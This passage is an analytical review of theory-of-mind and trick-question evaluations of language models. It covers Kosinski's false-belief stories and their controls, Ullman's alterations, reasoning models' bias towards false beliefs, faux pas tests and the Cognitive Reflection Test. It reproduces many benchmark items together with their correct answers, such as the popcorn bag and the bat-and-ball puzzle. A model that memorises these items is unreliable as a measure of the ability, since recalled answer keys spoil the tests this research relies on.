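The model then completes two sentences, with its memory reset in between. In one, Sam opens the bag and sees what it is full of (the right answer is "popcorn"), which tests whether the model has followed the story. In the other, she phones a friend to say what she has found a bag full of (the right answer is "chocolate"), which tests whether the model can predict her belief.

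Three control stories make Sam's belief true with as few changes as possible. In the first, she looks inside the bag before reading the label. In the second, the label is correct. In the third, a cousin phones to tell her that the bag has popcorn in it, and she believes the cousin. Kosinski then swapped popcorn and chocolate in all four stories, for a total of eight stories and 16 answers.

| Story | Contents | Sam's belief | Contents, reversed | Sam's belief, reversed |
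|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | popcorn | chocolate | chocolate | popcorn |
| Sam looks inside | popcorn | popcorn | chocolate | chocolate |
| Label is correct | popcorn | popcorn | chocolate | chocolate |
| Cousin tells Sam | popcorn | popcorn | chocolate | chocolate |

The next table shows how four respondents with fixed habits would do on this task.

| Habit | Right answers (of 16) | Stories that defeat it |
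|---|---|---|
| Always says "popcorn" | 8 | Reversed versions |
| Always names the real contents | 14 | Both false-belief stories |
| Knows the contents, assumes Sam is wrong | 10 | All six true-belief stories |
| Knows the contents, assumes Sam believes the label | 12 | Sam looks inside; cousin tells Sam |

If each answer counted separately, the respondent who always names the real contents would score 88% without attributing a single false belief. Under Kosinski's rule, all four respondents score zero. The test also needs the other two controls because someone who always trusts labels would pass the correct-label story.

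A model could still pass this task with a more elaborate shortcut. It could assume that Sam believes the label unless the story mentions someone looking inside or telling her the truth. That rule is close to what a person would use for labelled bags, and it wouldn't work for the moved objects. In the controls for those stories, the character watches the move, hears about it by phone, or comes back to an object in its original place.

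Kosinski also fed the popcorn story to GPT-4 one sentence at a time. After the first sentence, which mentions only a bag of popcorn, GPT-4 predicted that Sam would tell her friend about popcorn. The wrong label alone shifted its prediction only partly towards chocolate, and the shift was complete once the story said that Sam doesn't look inside.

The chance of solving a task by guessing depends on which prompts the respondent guesses on. Someone who picks between the two words at random on all 16 prompts has one chance in 65,536. Someone who always knows the contents but guesses at beliefs has one chance in 256, and would solve at least one of the 40 tasks about 14% of the time. But a model that names the real contents on every prompt except the belief prompts in the two false-belief stories, where it guesses, would solve a quarter of the tasks on average. GPT-3.5 solved 20%, so its score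 doesn't by itself rule out a mixture of habit and luck.

Kosinski ran the models at temperature zero, the shortcut Miller warns against. At a higher temperature, GPT-4 gave the wrong belief in 11.5% of 1,000 completions of the story in which Sam looks inside.

### How a gap of 5 points became 55

GPT-1, GPT-2 and the smaller GPT-3 models solved none of the tasks. GPT-3-davinci-002 (January 2022) solved 5%. GPT-3-davinci-003 (November 2022) and ChatGPT-3.5 (March 2023) each solved 20%. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 solved 75%.

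Before the revisions, davinci-003 scored 90% and GPT-4 scored 95%, a difference of two tasks. On the revised test, they were 55 points apart. The true-belief controls account for only part of this change, because Kosinski also rewrote the false-belief stories at his reviewers' request. The rewriting lowered davinci-003's score from 90% to 60%, and the controls then lowered it to 20%.

GPT-4 ended at 75%, and adding controls can't raise a score, so it must have scored at least 75% on the rewritten stories alone. The gap at that stage was between 15 and 40 points, and the controls added the remaining 15 to 40.

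The original test was too easy to separate the two models, which both scored near the ceiling. Davinci-003 seems to have scored that high partly by attributing false beliefs too readily. When the models also had to recognise true beliefs, davinci-003 failed two-thirds of the tasks it had been passing, while GPT-4 failed at most a quarter. However, all-or-nothing scoring steepens a trend by itself, so the 55-point difference between them doesn't measure how much the underlying ability grew.

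Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern with different controls. *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* compares Kosinski's original stories with 30 stories from ToMi, a computer-generated test that mixes true and false beliefs. On Kosinski's stories, davinci-003 and GPT-4 both scored 87%. On the ToMi stories, davinci-003 scored 21% and GPT-4 52% when questions about what one character believes another believes were left out. With those questions included, davinci-003 scored 10% and GPT-4 20%, both below GPT-3.5's 27%. The sample is small, but here too GPT-4 went from a tie to a clear lead on the simpler questions.

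Kosinski's statistics overstate the precision of his results. His confidence intervals and significance tests fit a sample of 80, as though he counted each of the 40 tasks twice, perhaps once in each direction. He gives GPT-4's interval as 66% to 84%, but the usual formula for 40 tasks gives about 62% to 88%. He reports that GPT-4 did significantly better on the labelled containers (90%) than on the moved objects (60%), but with 20 tasks of each kind, that difference has a p-value of about 0.07. The gap between GPT-4 and the two models at 20% is far too large to be due to chance.

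The models' scores on the two kinds of task correlate at 0.98, which Kosinski takes as a sign that both depend on one ability, perhaps the ability to detect false beliefs. But his 11 models range from GPT-1 to GPT-4, and scores on almost any two language tests would correlate strongly across such a range. His comparison with six-year-old children, who average about 75% in earlier studies, probably underrates GPT-4, because the children didn't have to get 16 linked answers right for one point.

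### Ullman's altered stories

Soon after the first preprint appeared, Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, altered two of Kosinski's stories in four ways each. He tested davinci-003, which he calls GPT-3.5. In all but one of the alterations, the character should no longer hold the false belief, and in the other, the question is about someone who never held it.

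| Alteration | Probability of the wrong answer about belief |
|---|---|
| The popcorn bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam can't read the label | 98% |
| A friend has told Sam what is in the bag | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |
| The cat is moved between transparent containers | 94% |
| The cat is on the containers, not in them | 97% |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | 97% |
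| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% |

Each story also had a second prompt about what the character would do or enjoy, and davinci-003 gave the wrong answer a higher probability on seven of those eight. The exception was the transparent bag, where it gave "popcorn" a probability of 58%. Ullman had first reported this as a failure too, but traced that result to an extra space in his original prompt. The space made "chocolate" the likelier answer, which suggests the model's reasoning about Sam was not very secure.

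Ullman argued that failures like these should outweigh a high average. If a machine answers 100 easy multiplication questions correctly but fails completely on 213 times 261, nobody should conclude that it has learned 99% of multiplication. The failure suggests that it memorised the easy answers, because a general method for multiplying would also work on larger numbers.

Ullman also rejected Kosinski's claim that if language models pass the standard tests, we must either credit them with theory of mind or doubt the tests. He argued that we can trust a test for children and still distrust it for machines, because we judge minds partly by the process that produces the behaviour. He chose not to provide a large collection of altered stories because future models could train on it.

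Kosinski replied in the revised paper that Ullman had used only two of the 40 tasks, and that a few failures can't establish how often a model fails. He added that no experiment can prove the absence of theory of mind. He also argued that a model can fail for an irrelevant reason, as a poor child might fail an intelligence test by not knowing what a regatta is. Davinci-003, for instance, might not understand transparency.

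Kosinski and Ullman are partly asking different questions. Kosinski asks how many tasks a model can solve, while Ullman asks what method it uses, and a few well-chosen failures can be enough to answer that. Kosinski's new controls also incorporate some of the criticism. The control with the cousin's phone call is nearly the same as Ullman's variation with the friend, and GPT-4 passed it in the popcorn task. However, none of the controls uses transparent containers.

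### GPT-4 fails where an older model succeeded

Shapira and colleagues addressed the complaint about sample size by applying Ullman's alterations to Kosinski's other stories. They wrote 183 questions in all and tested several GPT models. GPT-4 scored 97.5% on the original stories about moved objects. The next table compares it with davinci-002, a model from early 2022, on three of the alterations.

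| Altered story | davinci-002 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Question about the person who moved the object | 93.8% | 68.8% |
| Object is on the containers, not in them | 71.4% | 0% |
| Transparent containers | 66.7% | 0% |

GPT-4 also scored 83.3% when someone told the character about the move, and newer models had improved on this alteration. The scores come from small samples (93.8% is consistent with 15 right answers out of 16), but sampling noise doesn't explain a fall to zero on two alterations.

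In signal detection terms, counting each attribution of a false belief as a "yes", GPT-4 had a hit rate of 97.5% on the original stories. If all its mistakes on the altered stories were attributions of false beliefs, its false-alarm rate was about 17% when someone had told the character about the move and 100% when the character could see the object. GPT-4 was therefore sensitive to what characters hear but, on these items, completely insensitive to what they can see. A single accuracy figure for true-belief stories would have averaged these two results.

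Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why newer models might do worse. People rarely write stories in which a character correctly believes something obvious, so a model trained on human text may tend to predict a mistaken belief. Instruction tuning may add to this by training models to treat every detail in a request as relevant, so that even an unneeded label affects their answers. They also note that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 sometimes gave answers outside the two options, such as "both", and that these were scored as wrong.

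Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, looked for exactly where the models went wrong. They took 14 stories about wrongly labelled transparent containers and made the missing inferences explicit, one after another. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered each version of each story 20 times, choosing between two options.

| What the story states | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
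|---|---|---|
| The container is transparent | 22% | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside it | 19% | 20% |
| The character reads the label, then looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| She looks at it and recognises what is inside | 54% | 90% |

In the first version, both models scored far below the 50% chance level, so something was biasing them towards the label. Explaining transparency made no difference, so Kosinski's suggestion that a model might not know the word "transparent" doesn't seem to explain the low scores. GPT-4 failed to infer that someone who looks at a transparent container knows what is in it.

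Pi and colleagues checked whether the extra words alone had helped. GPT-4 scored only 27% when the story said that the character recognised the words on the *label*, and 56% when it said that she "visualizes" the contents. The word "recognizes" nearly gives the answer away, but GPT-3.5 still scored little better than chance with the same wording.

Here too, changing the test created a gap between generations. The models were level on the transparent containers, but GPT-4 led by 35 points once the story supplied the missing step. Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 was doing more than matching familiar stories, but that its theory of mind was less robust than a person's. That seems fair, because knowing that people recognise what they look at is part of theory of mind. Unlike the regatta example, this failure can't be dismissed as a gap in general knowledge.

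### People also failed half of the alterations

Ullman and Shapira's team both assumed that people would find the altered stories easy. Strachan and colleagues tested 757 people on such alterations and found that people failed half of them. The GPT models also did poorly, as they had in the earlier studies.

This result weakens any argument based on a single altered story. If most people also say that John will look for the cat in the wrong glass chest, a model's giving that answer doesn't show that it lacks something people have. Strachan and colleagues point out that people and models may both be following the familiar script, or may not be taking the chest's transparency into account at all. The result is also a reason not to weight every alteration equally, because the alterations that people pass are much better evidence about models than the ones people fail.

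It doesn't remove the difficulty for GPT-4, however. Ullman's multiplication argument was about whether the model had learned a general method, and people might have such a method and still fail a trick question. To find out, a researcher would need to compare people and models story by story and check whether people improve when given a hint, as Pi and colleagues did for the models.

### Reasoning models that see false beliefs everywhere

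Later models write out a chain of thought before answering, which ought to help with stories like these. Kim, Sclar and colleagues tested several of these models in 2025 on a paraphrased version of ToMi, and *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) reprints the results. In the table below, d' and c are calculated by counting the attribution of a false belief as a "yes" and assuming that every error on a true-belief item was such an attribution. "Effort" is a setting for how long the model reasons.

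| Model | False-belief items | True-belief items | Average | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 80.5% | 59.5% | 0.57 | +0.58 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5% | 65.5% | 64.0% | 0.72 | +0.04 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64.0% | 2.01 | −1.57 |
| o1-preview | 100% | 36.0% | 68.0% | 2.45 (adjusted) | −1.58 |
| o1, high effort | 97.0% | 49.0% | 73.0% | 1.86 | −0.95 |

On false-belief items, o1-preview beat GPT-4o by 61.5 points, but on true-belief items it lost by 44.5, so its average score was 8.5 points higher. If each false-belief item were paired with a true-belief item and a model got credit only for answering both correctly, o1-preview would score 36%, the same as its true-belief score, because it got every false-belief item right. GPT-4o would score between 19% and 38.5%, depending on how its errors were distributed across the pairs. The change from GPT-4o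 to o1-preview would then be between a 17-point gain and a 2.5-point loss.

True-belief controls can therefore widen or narrow the gap between an older model and a newer one. They widened the gap between davinci-003 and GPT-4 because davinci-003 had relied more on the response bias that the controls detect, but they narrow the gap between GPT-4o and o1-preview because the newer model is the one with that bias.

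With more reasoning, o3-mini's accuracy on false beliefs rose by 37 points and its accuracy on true beliefs fell by the same amount. Judged by average accuracy, the extra reasoning changed only its bias. The d' figures imply that its sensitivity also rose, but d' is less reliable when the criterion has moved this far. For o1, accuracy on true beliefs rose from 37% at low effort to 49% at high effort, while accuracy on false beliefs barely changed.

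One plausible cause is that these models recognise the type of story. De Haan and colleagues found reasoning in which models identified a story as a classic false-belief test. Anthropic's Claude did this with one altered story, then gave the answer that would have been right for the standard version.

### GPT-5 and the altered stories

De Haan and colleagues also tested GPT-5, set to reason at length. It got full marks on the Sally-Anne test, on a harder version that asks what one character thinks another believes, and on a set of stories about lies, jokes, sarcasm and double bluffs. Because Ullman's stories were public and might have been in the training data, de Haan and colleagues wrote new ones based on the same alterations. They scored the models' reasons as well as their answers.

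GPT-5 did well on most of these, including a see-through shoe box and characters who had heard the truth from someone else. It got half marks when a flower moved between two transparent containers, and none when the flower moved from the top of a chest to the top of a suitcase. No model got full marks on either. Across the seven alterations that de Haan and colleagues scored, GPT-5 got 9.5 of 14 points, while Claude got 10 when it reasoned first and 7 when it didn't.

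De Haan and colleagues think the two hard stories require a mental picture of the room, which people form so easily that they don't notice. They attribute the other gains mainly to more powerful models, and partly to reasoning that helps a model more reliably find solutions it could already reach.

Some of the failures may be due to the stories. In Ullman's version, John looks around the room before the question. In the new version, Adu only enters the room, not knowing what happened while he was away. "On the chest" is then a reasonable answer to where Adu thinks the flower is, at least for the first second or two. GPT-5 scored zero on another question, which asks which way a driver who can't read will turn at a road sign, but the story doesn't give enough information to answer it. With one story per alteration and no human scores, these failures are suggestive at best.

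Performance jumped clearly from GPT-4o to GPT-5 in a different experiment, reported by Yongsatianchot in the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2026* (edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026). In the story, Alice puts a violin in the blue one of four containers and goes out. Her sister then moves the violin and rearranges the containers. The model must give the probability that Alice will look first in each container. The right answer is blue, which would get 25% if the model spread the probability evenly.

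GPT-5 put about 100% on blue, however little it reasoned. GPT-4o put 43% on blue when the story said only that the violin was now in "another container", and about 77% when the story named the container. The smaller GPT-4o-mini put 12% to 35% on blue. GPT-5's lead over GPT-4o was therefore 57 points when the container was unnamed and 23 points when it was named, although naming it has no bearing on what Alice believes.

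GPT-4o made two kinds of mistake. Sometimes it answered the wrong question, spreading its probabilities over the places where the violin might really be. At other times it assigned all the probability to whichever container now stood where the blue one had been, as if Alice would choose by position and ignore colour.

In the original version of this experiment, people gave blue a probability of only 59% to 71%. Their own knowledge of where the violin is biases their predictions about Alice, an effect called the curse of knowledge. GPT-5 did not show this effect. When Yongsatianchot asked GPT-5 to predict how people would answer, it guessed 80% to 85%, underestimating how much people err.

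The experiment has no true-belief control. Alice never sees the move or hears about it, so a model that always names the original container would get a perfect score. The results for o1-preview make this a real possibility. One more condition, in which Alice watches her sister move the violin, would show whether GPT-5 scored 100% by tracking Alice's belief or by always giving that answer. GPT-6 Sol's results on the stricter test by You and colleagues do suggest that the newest models can handle simple beliefs.

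### Does one model of the mind produce all the answers?

Linked questions can also test whether a model's answers are consistent with each other, whatever the correct answers are. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) uses two problems with the same logical structure. In one, Jason stands next to a box, with a basket about 50 steps away. He has beliefs about which fruit each contains, and he may like or dislike each fruit. In the other, a visitor to a film festival chooses between a film that starts in 5 minutes and one that starts in 90. GPT-4o had to predict each character's choice for every combination of beliefs, tastes and facts.

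Always predicting the nearby box would be right 85% of the time. GPT-4o did more than follow this rule, since its predictions agreed better with a model that combines beliefs, desires and costs. But its predictions for the fruit correlated only 0.48 with its predictions for the films. When it had to work backwards from an action, the correlation was 0.78 for inferred beliefs and 0.18 for inferred desires. These inferences also often failed to match its own forward predictions.

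Muchovej and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o's answers don't come from a single, abstract theory of mind. The evidence points that way, but the two problems may be less alike than the team intended. Waiting an extra 85 minutes for a film is a bigger sacrifice than walking 50 steps, so a sensible respondent might predict different choices. The expected correlation of 1 or close to it also needs checking against people, who did worse than expected on Ullman's stories. Although the paper is recent, the team tested an older model, running the May 2024 version of GPT-4o in November 2024, before GPT-5 existed.

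*OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea of linked questions by asking a model to list the relevant beliefs of every character in a story. In its example, Alice moves a ball from a box to a basket while Bob is out. The model correctly says that Bob will look in the box, but it gets Bob's belief about Alice's belief wrong. It would have received full marks on a standard false-belief question. On 895 stories, the best model's F1 score, which penalises both missing and invented beliefs, was only 61.6%. Models had particular trouble working out which facts each character knew. A language model wrote most of the answer key and people validated a small subset, so errors in the key may account for some of the models' disagreement with it.

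Evidence from open models, whose internal activity researchers can inspect, suggests that success on false-belief stories doesn't have to come from mechanisms specific to reasoning about minds. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) worked mainly with Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized model, and found a group of components that tracks whether a representation differs from the current state of the world. The same components were active for stories about an out-of-date photograph, which require no understanding of what anyone thinks. They leave open whether the model also does something specific to beliefs.

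Such a mechanism would be enough for the standard stories but not for Kosinski's controls. In the controls, the label on the bag is still wrong, but Sam has looked inside, so the model has to work out that Sam knows what the bag contains despite the label. Davinci-003 usually failed to do this, while GPT-4 usually succeeded.

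## The faux pas test: a perfect score from bias and a low score from caution

A faux pas is a remark that hurts or embarrasses someone because the speaker doesn't know, or has forgotten, something important. To recognise one, a reader has to work out both that the listener will be upset and that the speaker didn't mean to upset them. Psychologists based a test on such remarks for children aged about 7 to 11, who find the standard false-belief stories easy.

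Strachan and colleagues gave the faux pas test to the same models that had all scored close to 100% on their false-belief stories, but the scores varied widely. GPT-3.5 scored near zero, and GPT-4 scored well below people. LLaMA2-70B, the largest LLaMA2 model and otherwise the weakest of the three, outscored the human participants. Follow-up experiments suggest that much of LLaMA2's score came from a response bias, and that GPT-4 lost points because it was cautious.

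### A test with a fixed answer

In one story, Jill has just moved house and put up new curtains. Her friend Lisa comes round, calls the curtains horrible and hopes that Jill will replace them. The respondent then answers four questions:

1. Did someone say something they should not have said? (The right answer is always "yes".)
2. What did they say that they should not have said?
3. A question about the events of the story.
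4. Did Lisa know that the curtains were new? (The right answer is always "no".)

The usual rule gives credit only if all four answers are right. Strachan and colleagues scored only the answer to the last question, the knowledge question. Some people had answered "no" to the offence question, which comes first, because they didn't want to blame a speaker who didn't know better. An answer to the knowledge question counted as right only if it was a definite "no".

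Fifty-one people took the test, and each model took it in 15 separate chats. LLaMA2-70B got a perfect score in 14 of its 15 chats. By the paper's estimates, LLaMA2-70B scored about 10 points above people, GPT-4 about 40 points below them and GPT-3.5 about 80 points below them. Strachan and colleagues report in their supplement that scoring all four questions lowered the human results but did not change this order.

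The correct answer to the knowledge question is always that the speaker didn't know, so a respondent that assumes ignorance in every story will score 100%, and the results can't separate sensitivity from bias. The published test includes ten control stories in which nobody commits a faux pas, but Strachan and colleagues didn't use them.

*How Well Do Large Language Models Perform on Faux Pas Tests?* (Shapira, Zwirn and Goldberg, 2023) included control stories. Of two older Google models, Flan-T5-large answered the offence question correctly for nine of the ten faux pas stories and T5-11b for eight, but both wrongly found an offensive remark in all ten control stories. ChatGPT recognised only six of the faux pas but was right about every control story. On the faux pas stories alone, it would have ranked below the two older models, which answered "yes" to almost everything.

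### Why the GPT models failed

The GPT models identified Lisa's remark as hurtful to Jill and sometimes explained why. On the knowledge question, only two of 349 responses said that the speaker knew. Nearly all the errors were statements that the story didn't give enough information to tell.

Strachan and colleagues considered three explanations for this. To distinguish between these, they replaced the knowledge question with one about whether it was *more likely* that Lisa knew or didn't know.

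| Explanation | Expected response to the new question |
|---|---|
| The model can't infer what the speaker knew | It doesn't produce the right answer |
| It thinks of the right answer but can't choose between that and others | It presents several answers as equally plausible |
| It finds the right answer the likeliest but is too cautious to commit to it | It says that Lisa probably didn't know |

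GPT-4 answered "didn't know" every time. GPT-3.5 failed to recognise the faux pas in about 9% of cases and needed a follow-up prompt in about 3%, so it scored roughly 90%. The gap between the two models' scores therefore shrank from about 40 points to about 10 on the same stories.

In signal detection terms, the new wording changed the criterion. A respondent asked whether Lisa knew has to decide how sure to be before answering, while one asked whether it is more likely that she knew or didn't know can answer on anything better than even odds.

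The study by Shapira, Zwirn and Goldberg supports the same conclusion. They told models to answer yes or no and, if in doubt, to choose the most probable answer. ChatGPT, then a version of GPT-3.5, got the knowledge question right for seven of the ten published faux pas stories. When Strachan and colleagues used the same ten stories without that instruction, GPT-3.5 scored near zero.

It is less clear how well the models understood why Lisa spoke as she did. Strachan and colleagues read the explanations that came with the right answers and found that the most common kind was circular. One response said that Lisa probably didn't know the curtains were new because she had commented without realising that Jill had just bought them. Few responses gave a full explanation, for example by saying what the speaker would have done if she had known.

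The team also rescored the original answers, giving credit to any that mentioned that the speaker might not know, and the scores barely rose. So in most of their failures, the models had not raised that possibility. They answered that the speaker didn't know only when the question offered this as one of two options. Someone choosing between those options at random would be right half the time, and someone who always assumed ignorance would again be right every time.

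### Stories in which the speaker probably knows

One referee raised this problem of bias, according to Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information* for the paper. After another referee asked for an open model, the team tested LLaMA2, and its perfect score made the problem more pressing. Strachan and colleagues responded with a second control that varied what the speaker knew.

They wrote six new stories with three endings each. In one story, Michael was an awkward boy who wrote poetry at school but has since become confident. At a reunion he meets Amanda, who was in his English class.

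| Version | What Amanda says to Michael | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Faux pas | She hopes that an awkward boy who wrote poetry isn't there | She doesn't recognise him |
| Neutral | She asks where the bar is | Nothing either way |
| Knowledge implied | She asks whether he still writes poetry | She recognises him |

The respondent then judges whether Amanda probably realised who Michael was. A respondent who always assumes ignorance will give the same answer to all three versions.

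GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a new sample of 900 people all said "didn't know" more often for the faux pas than for the neutral version of the story, and "knew" more often when the remark implied knowledge than in the neutral version. LLaMA2 also said "didn't know" more often for the faux pas than for the neutral version, so its answers were not completely fixed. But its answers did not differ significantly between the neutral version and the one that implied knowledge (p = 0.18).

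Strachan and colleagues conclude that LLaMA2's perfect score on the original test may reflect a bias towards attributing ignorance. That is plausible, but this result is weak evidence for it, because with a Bayes factor of 0.56 the data favour "no difference" over "some difference" by less than two to one.

The significance tests also treat 15 runs of the same story as 15 independent observations, so six stories become 90 observations per version. If each model had given the same answer to a story every time, the chi-square values would be 15 times too large. Dividing them by 15 would leave only GPT-4's shift between the neutral and faux pas versions significant at the usual 5% level, and only without a correction for multiple tests. The true strength of the evidence lies between this worst case and the published figures.

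The answers to the offence question show a much clearer bias. The table gives the percentage of respondents or runs that reported an inappropriate remark. The last column is balanced accuracy, calculated here from the faux pas and neutral versions.

| Respondent | Faux pas | Neutral | Knowledge implied | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 84% | 19% | 30% | 82% |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 15% | 28% | 92% |
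| GPT-3.5 | 100% | 71% | 88% | 64% |
| LLaMA2-70B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% |

LLaMA2 reported an offensive remark in every story, including the one in which Amanda asks where the bar is. It ranked first of the three models on the original test but last on this one, at chance level. If the test had used only the faux pas versions, all three models would have scored perfectly on the offence question and people would have ranked last.

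This control also widened the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 again. Rewording the knowledge question had cut GPT-4's lead to about 10 points, but GPT-4 led by 28 points on the offence question once neutral stories were counted. The two leads can't be subtracted because they come from different questions and different stories. They do show that GPT-3.5 was too reluctant to say what a speaker knew and, as a separate problem, too ready to say that a speaker had given offence.

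Part of the bias may come from the test. The second question, about what the speaker should not have said, implies that there was an offensive remark, yet it appeared with every story. Shapira, Zwirn and Goldberg found that all their models except ChatGPT failed this question on every control story. GPT-3 failed it even though it had correctly answered for all ten controls that nobody had said anything wrong. When a model is given all four questions at once, the second could bias its answer to the first towards "yes".

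### Is "not enough information" a wrong answer?

The curtains story doesn't specify whether Lisa knew, so GPT-4's usual answer was literally true. One referee raised the same point about another story, in which Uncle Tom says something rude about apple pie to a relative who has baked him one. The referee agreed with ChatGPT that Tom might have known what kind of pie it was, and thought it questionable to penalise a non-committal answer.

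Strachan and colleagues replied that people disagreed unusually often about that story, with 78% giving the expected answer. They used the curtains story as the paper's example instead, on which 92% agreed. They added that people almost never said they couldn't tell.

The answers don't strictly follow from the text, so the scoring key is based on how people interpret the stories. This is a fair standard for a test of ordinary social understanding, because people constantly have to act on the most likely explanation of what someone said. By that standard, GPT-4 answered the original question badly, but its low score doesn't show that it couldn't work out what Lisa probably knew.

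GPT-4's caution also depended on the evidence. In the second control, it gave uncertain answers in 42 of 90 neutral runs, but in only 6 faux pas runs and 17 runs that implied knowledge. People gave uncertain answers about 9% of the time in the neutral version, while GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2 never did. When Amanda has only asked for directions to the bar, "impossible to tell" is arguably the best answer. A scoring key that marks every uncertain answer wrong would penalise GPT-4 for this answer and reward a model that guessed.

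The comparison in *Does ChatGPT have a typical or atypical theory of mind?* (Attanasio, Mazza and colleagues, 2024) has a similar problem. In one story, a woman tells a boy that she will have to drown her kittens if nobody takes them. ChatGPT-3.5 recognised that she was trying to persuade him but said that it couldn't determine whether her statement was true. The researchers marked this answer wrong and suggested that the model had failed to put the information in the story together.

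Reluctance to call someone a liar without proof would explain that answer equally well. ChatGPT-3.5 got 11 of the 13 stories right and ChatGPT-4 got all 13, so this one cautious answer accounts for half of the gap. ChatGPT-3.5's other mistake was a real failure of inference, since it said that a boy might look for his racket where a known liar had told him it was.

### Where the caution comes from

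Strachan and colleagues suspect that GPT-4's caution came from training meant to reduce false statements and stop users from relying on the model too much. One referee went further and wrote that safety training was the only issue, and that GPT-4 was "absolutely at human level". The experiments support the idea that GPT-4 was cautious, but they can't show why, because the team couldn't test the model before and after that training.

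Two results cast doubt on a simple version of the explanation. Meta had also tuned LLaMA2-70B for conversation, but the model showed no such caution. Another referee pointed out that GPT-4 did better than people at interpreting hints, which requires going beyond what a story states. Strachan and colleagues answer that a question about a hint invites speculation, while the knowledge question requires the model to commit to a conclusion. They may be right, but they proposed this after seeing the results.

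Aoshima and Akiyama (2025), in *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, compared open models before and after the training that follows text prediction. This training improved the models' general reading comprehension but tended to lower their accuracy on harder theory-of-mind tasks. Aoshima and Akiyama also warn that safety training can stop a model from answering, and recommend asking it which interpretation is more plausible, as Strachan and colleagues did. Without that check, a fall in accuracy after training could reflect lost ability, added caution or both.

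### Later tests

In *Applied Theory of Mind and Large Language Models* (2026), Holl-Etten, Schnaderbeck and colleagues gave models an adult version of the faux pas test and told them to choose the single most likely answer. They recorded words such as "maybe" separately instead of deducting points for them. GPT-4 scored 92% in both English and German, and GPT-3.5 scored 84% and 80%. People had averaged 95% in an earlier study. The gap between the generations was 8 to 12 points, close to the 10 points that Strachan and colleagues found after rewording their question.

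GPT-4 also hedged more than GPT-3.5, in 36% of its English answers against 30%. Under a rule that marked every hedge as wrong, it would have lost more points than the weaker model. Holl-Etten and colleagues point out that their test also had different questions and used a later version of GPT-4, so the better scores may not be due to the instruction alone. Their scores count only the stories that contain a faux pas, so a model biased towards finding one could still do well.

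The paper appeared in 2026, but its data are from November 2023. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the three-version control with GPT-5 or a later model. De Haan and colleagues tested GPT-5 on several classic theory-of-mind tests, but not on faux pas. Bawatneh and colleagues included faux pas stories in their benchmark, but they asked for lists of beliefs, so their results can't be compared with the scores above. A repeat would need new stories, because Strachan and colleagues have put theirs online with the answers.

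Without such a control, a newer model's higher score on the original faux pas test would not show that it was better than GPT-4 at working out what speakers know. A model that was only more willing to commit to an answer would also score higher.

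## Trick questions in arithmetic and general knowledge: scores that fall before they jump

GPT-4 lost points on the faux pas test because it did not commit to the most obvious conclusion. The Cognitive Reflection Test, which the psychologist Shane Frederick published in 2005, detects the opposite tendency with three short arithmetic puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents. If it cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together would cost $1.20.

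Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023), in *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, gave trick questions to 455 people and ten OpenAI models, from GPT-1 to GPT-4. Scores fell from 15% for each of two small versions of GPT-3 to 5% for the much more capable davinci-003, so testing only up to that model would have suggested that the models were getting worse. ChatGPT-3.5 then got 59% and GPT-4 about 95%. People got 38%.

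### Two hundred new questions

The three original puzzles and their solutions were probably in the models' training data, so Hagendorff and colleagues prepared 50 new versions of each. They added 50 semantic illusions, which are questions with a false assumption that readers tend to overlook. The classic example is "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?", where the correct name is Noah.

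| Kind | Example | Right answer | Tempting answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price puzzle | A potato and a camera cost $1.40 together, and the potato costs $1 more. What does the camera cost? | $0.20 | $0.40 |
| Worker puzzle | 7 people take 7 hours to tailor 7 jackets. How long do 4 people take to tailor 4? | 7 hours | 4 hours |
| Doubling puzzle | A bat colony doubles every day and fills a cave in 60 days. How long does it take to fill half? | 59 days | 30 days |
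| Semantic illusion | Where on their bodies do whales have their gills? | Whales have no gills | On the sides of the head |

The team sorted the answers into three groups: correct, intuitive (the wrong answer the question is designed to prompt), and atypical (wrong in some other way). GPT-1's reply to the bat puzzle, "a lot", was atypical.

A model might give the tempting answer to a semantic illusion because it lacks the relevant knowledge. Whenever a model gave that answer, the researchers reset it and asked about the relevant fact directly, for example whether whales have gills. If the model got that wrong, they reclassified its first answer as atypical. The intuitive group therefore contains only mistakes that the model had the knowledge to avoid.

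### Right answers from copying

The two small versions of GPT-3, babbage and curie, earned all but one of their points on the worker puzzles. These models tended to repeat the most frequent number in a question, which in worker puzzles is also the answer. In the jacket example, 7 appears three times and 4 appears twice. Blind guessing should score close to zero on open questions like these, but a model that always repeats the most frequent number could get every worker puzzle right without doing any arithmetic.

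The study's preprint, *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2022, later updated), breaks the scores down by type of puzzle. The last column leaves out the worker puzzles.

| Respondent | Price | Worker | Doubling | All three | Price and doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3-babbage | 0% | 44% | 0% | 15% | 0% |
| GPT-3-curie | 0% | 42% | 2% | 15% | 1% |
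| GPT-3-davinci-003 | 0% | 2% | 12% | 5% | 6% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 100% | 24% | 56% | 59% | 78% |
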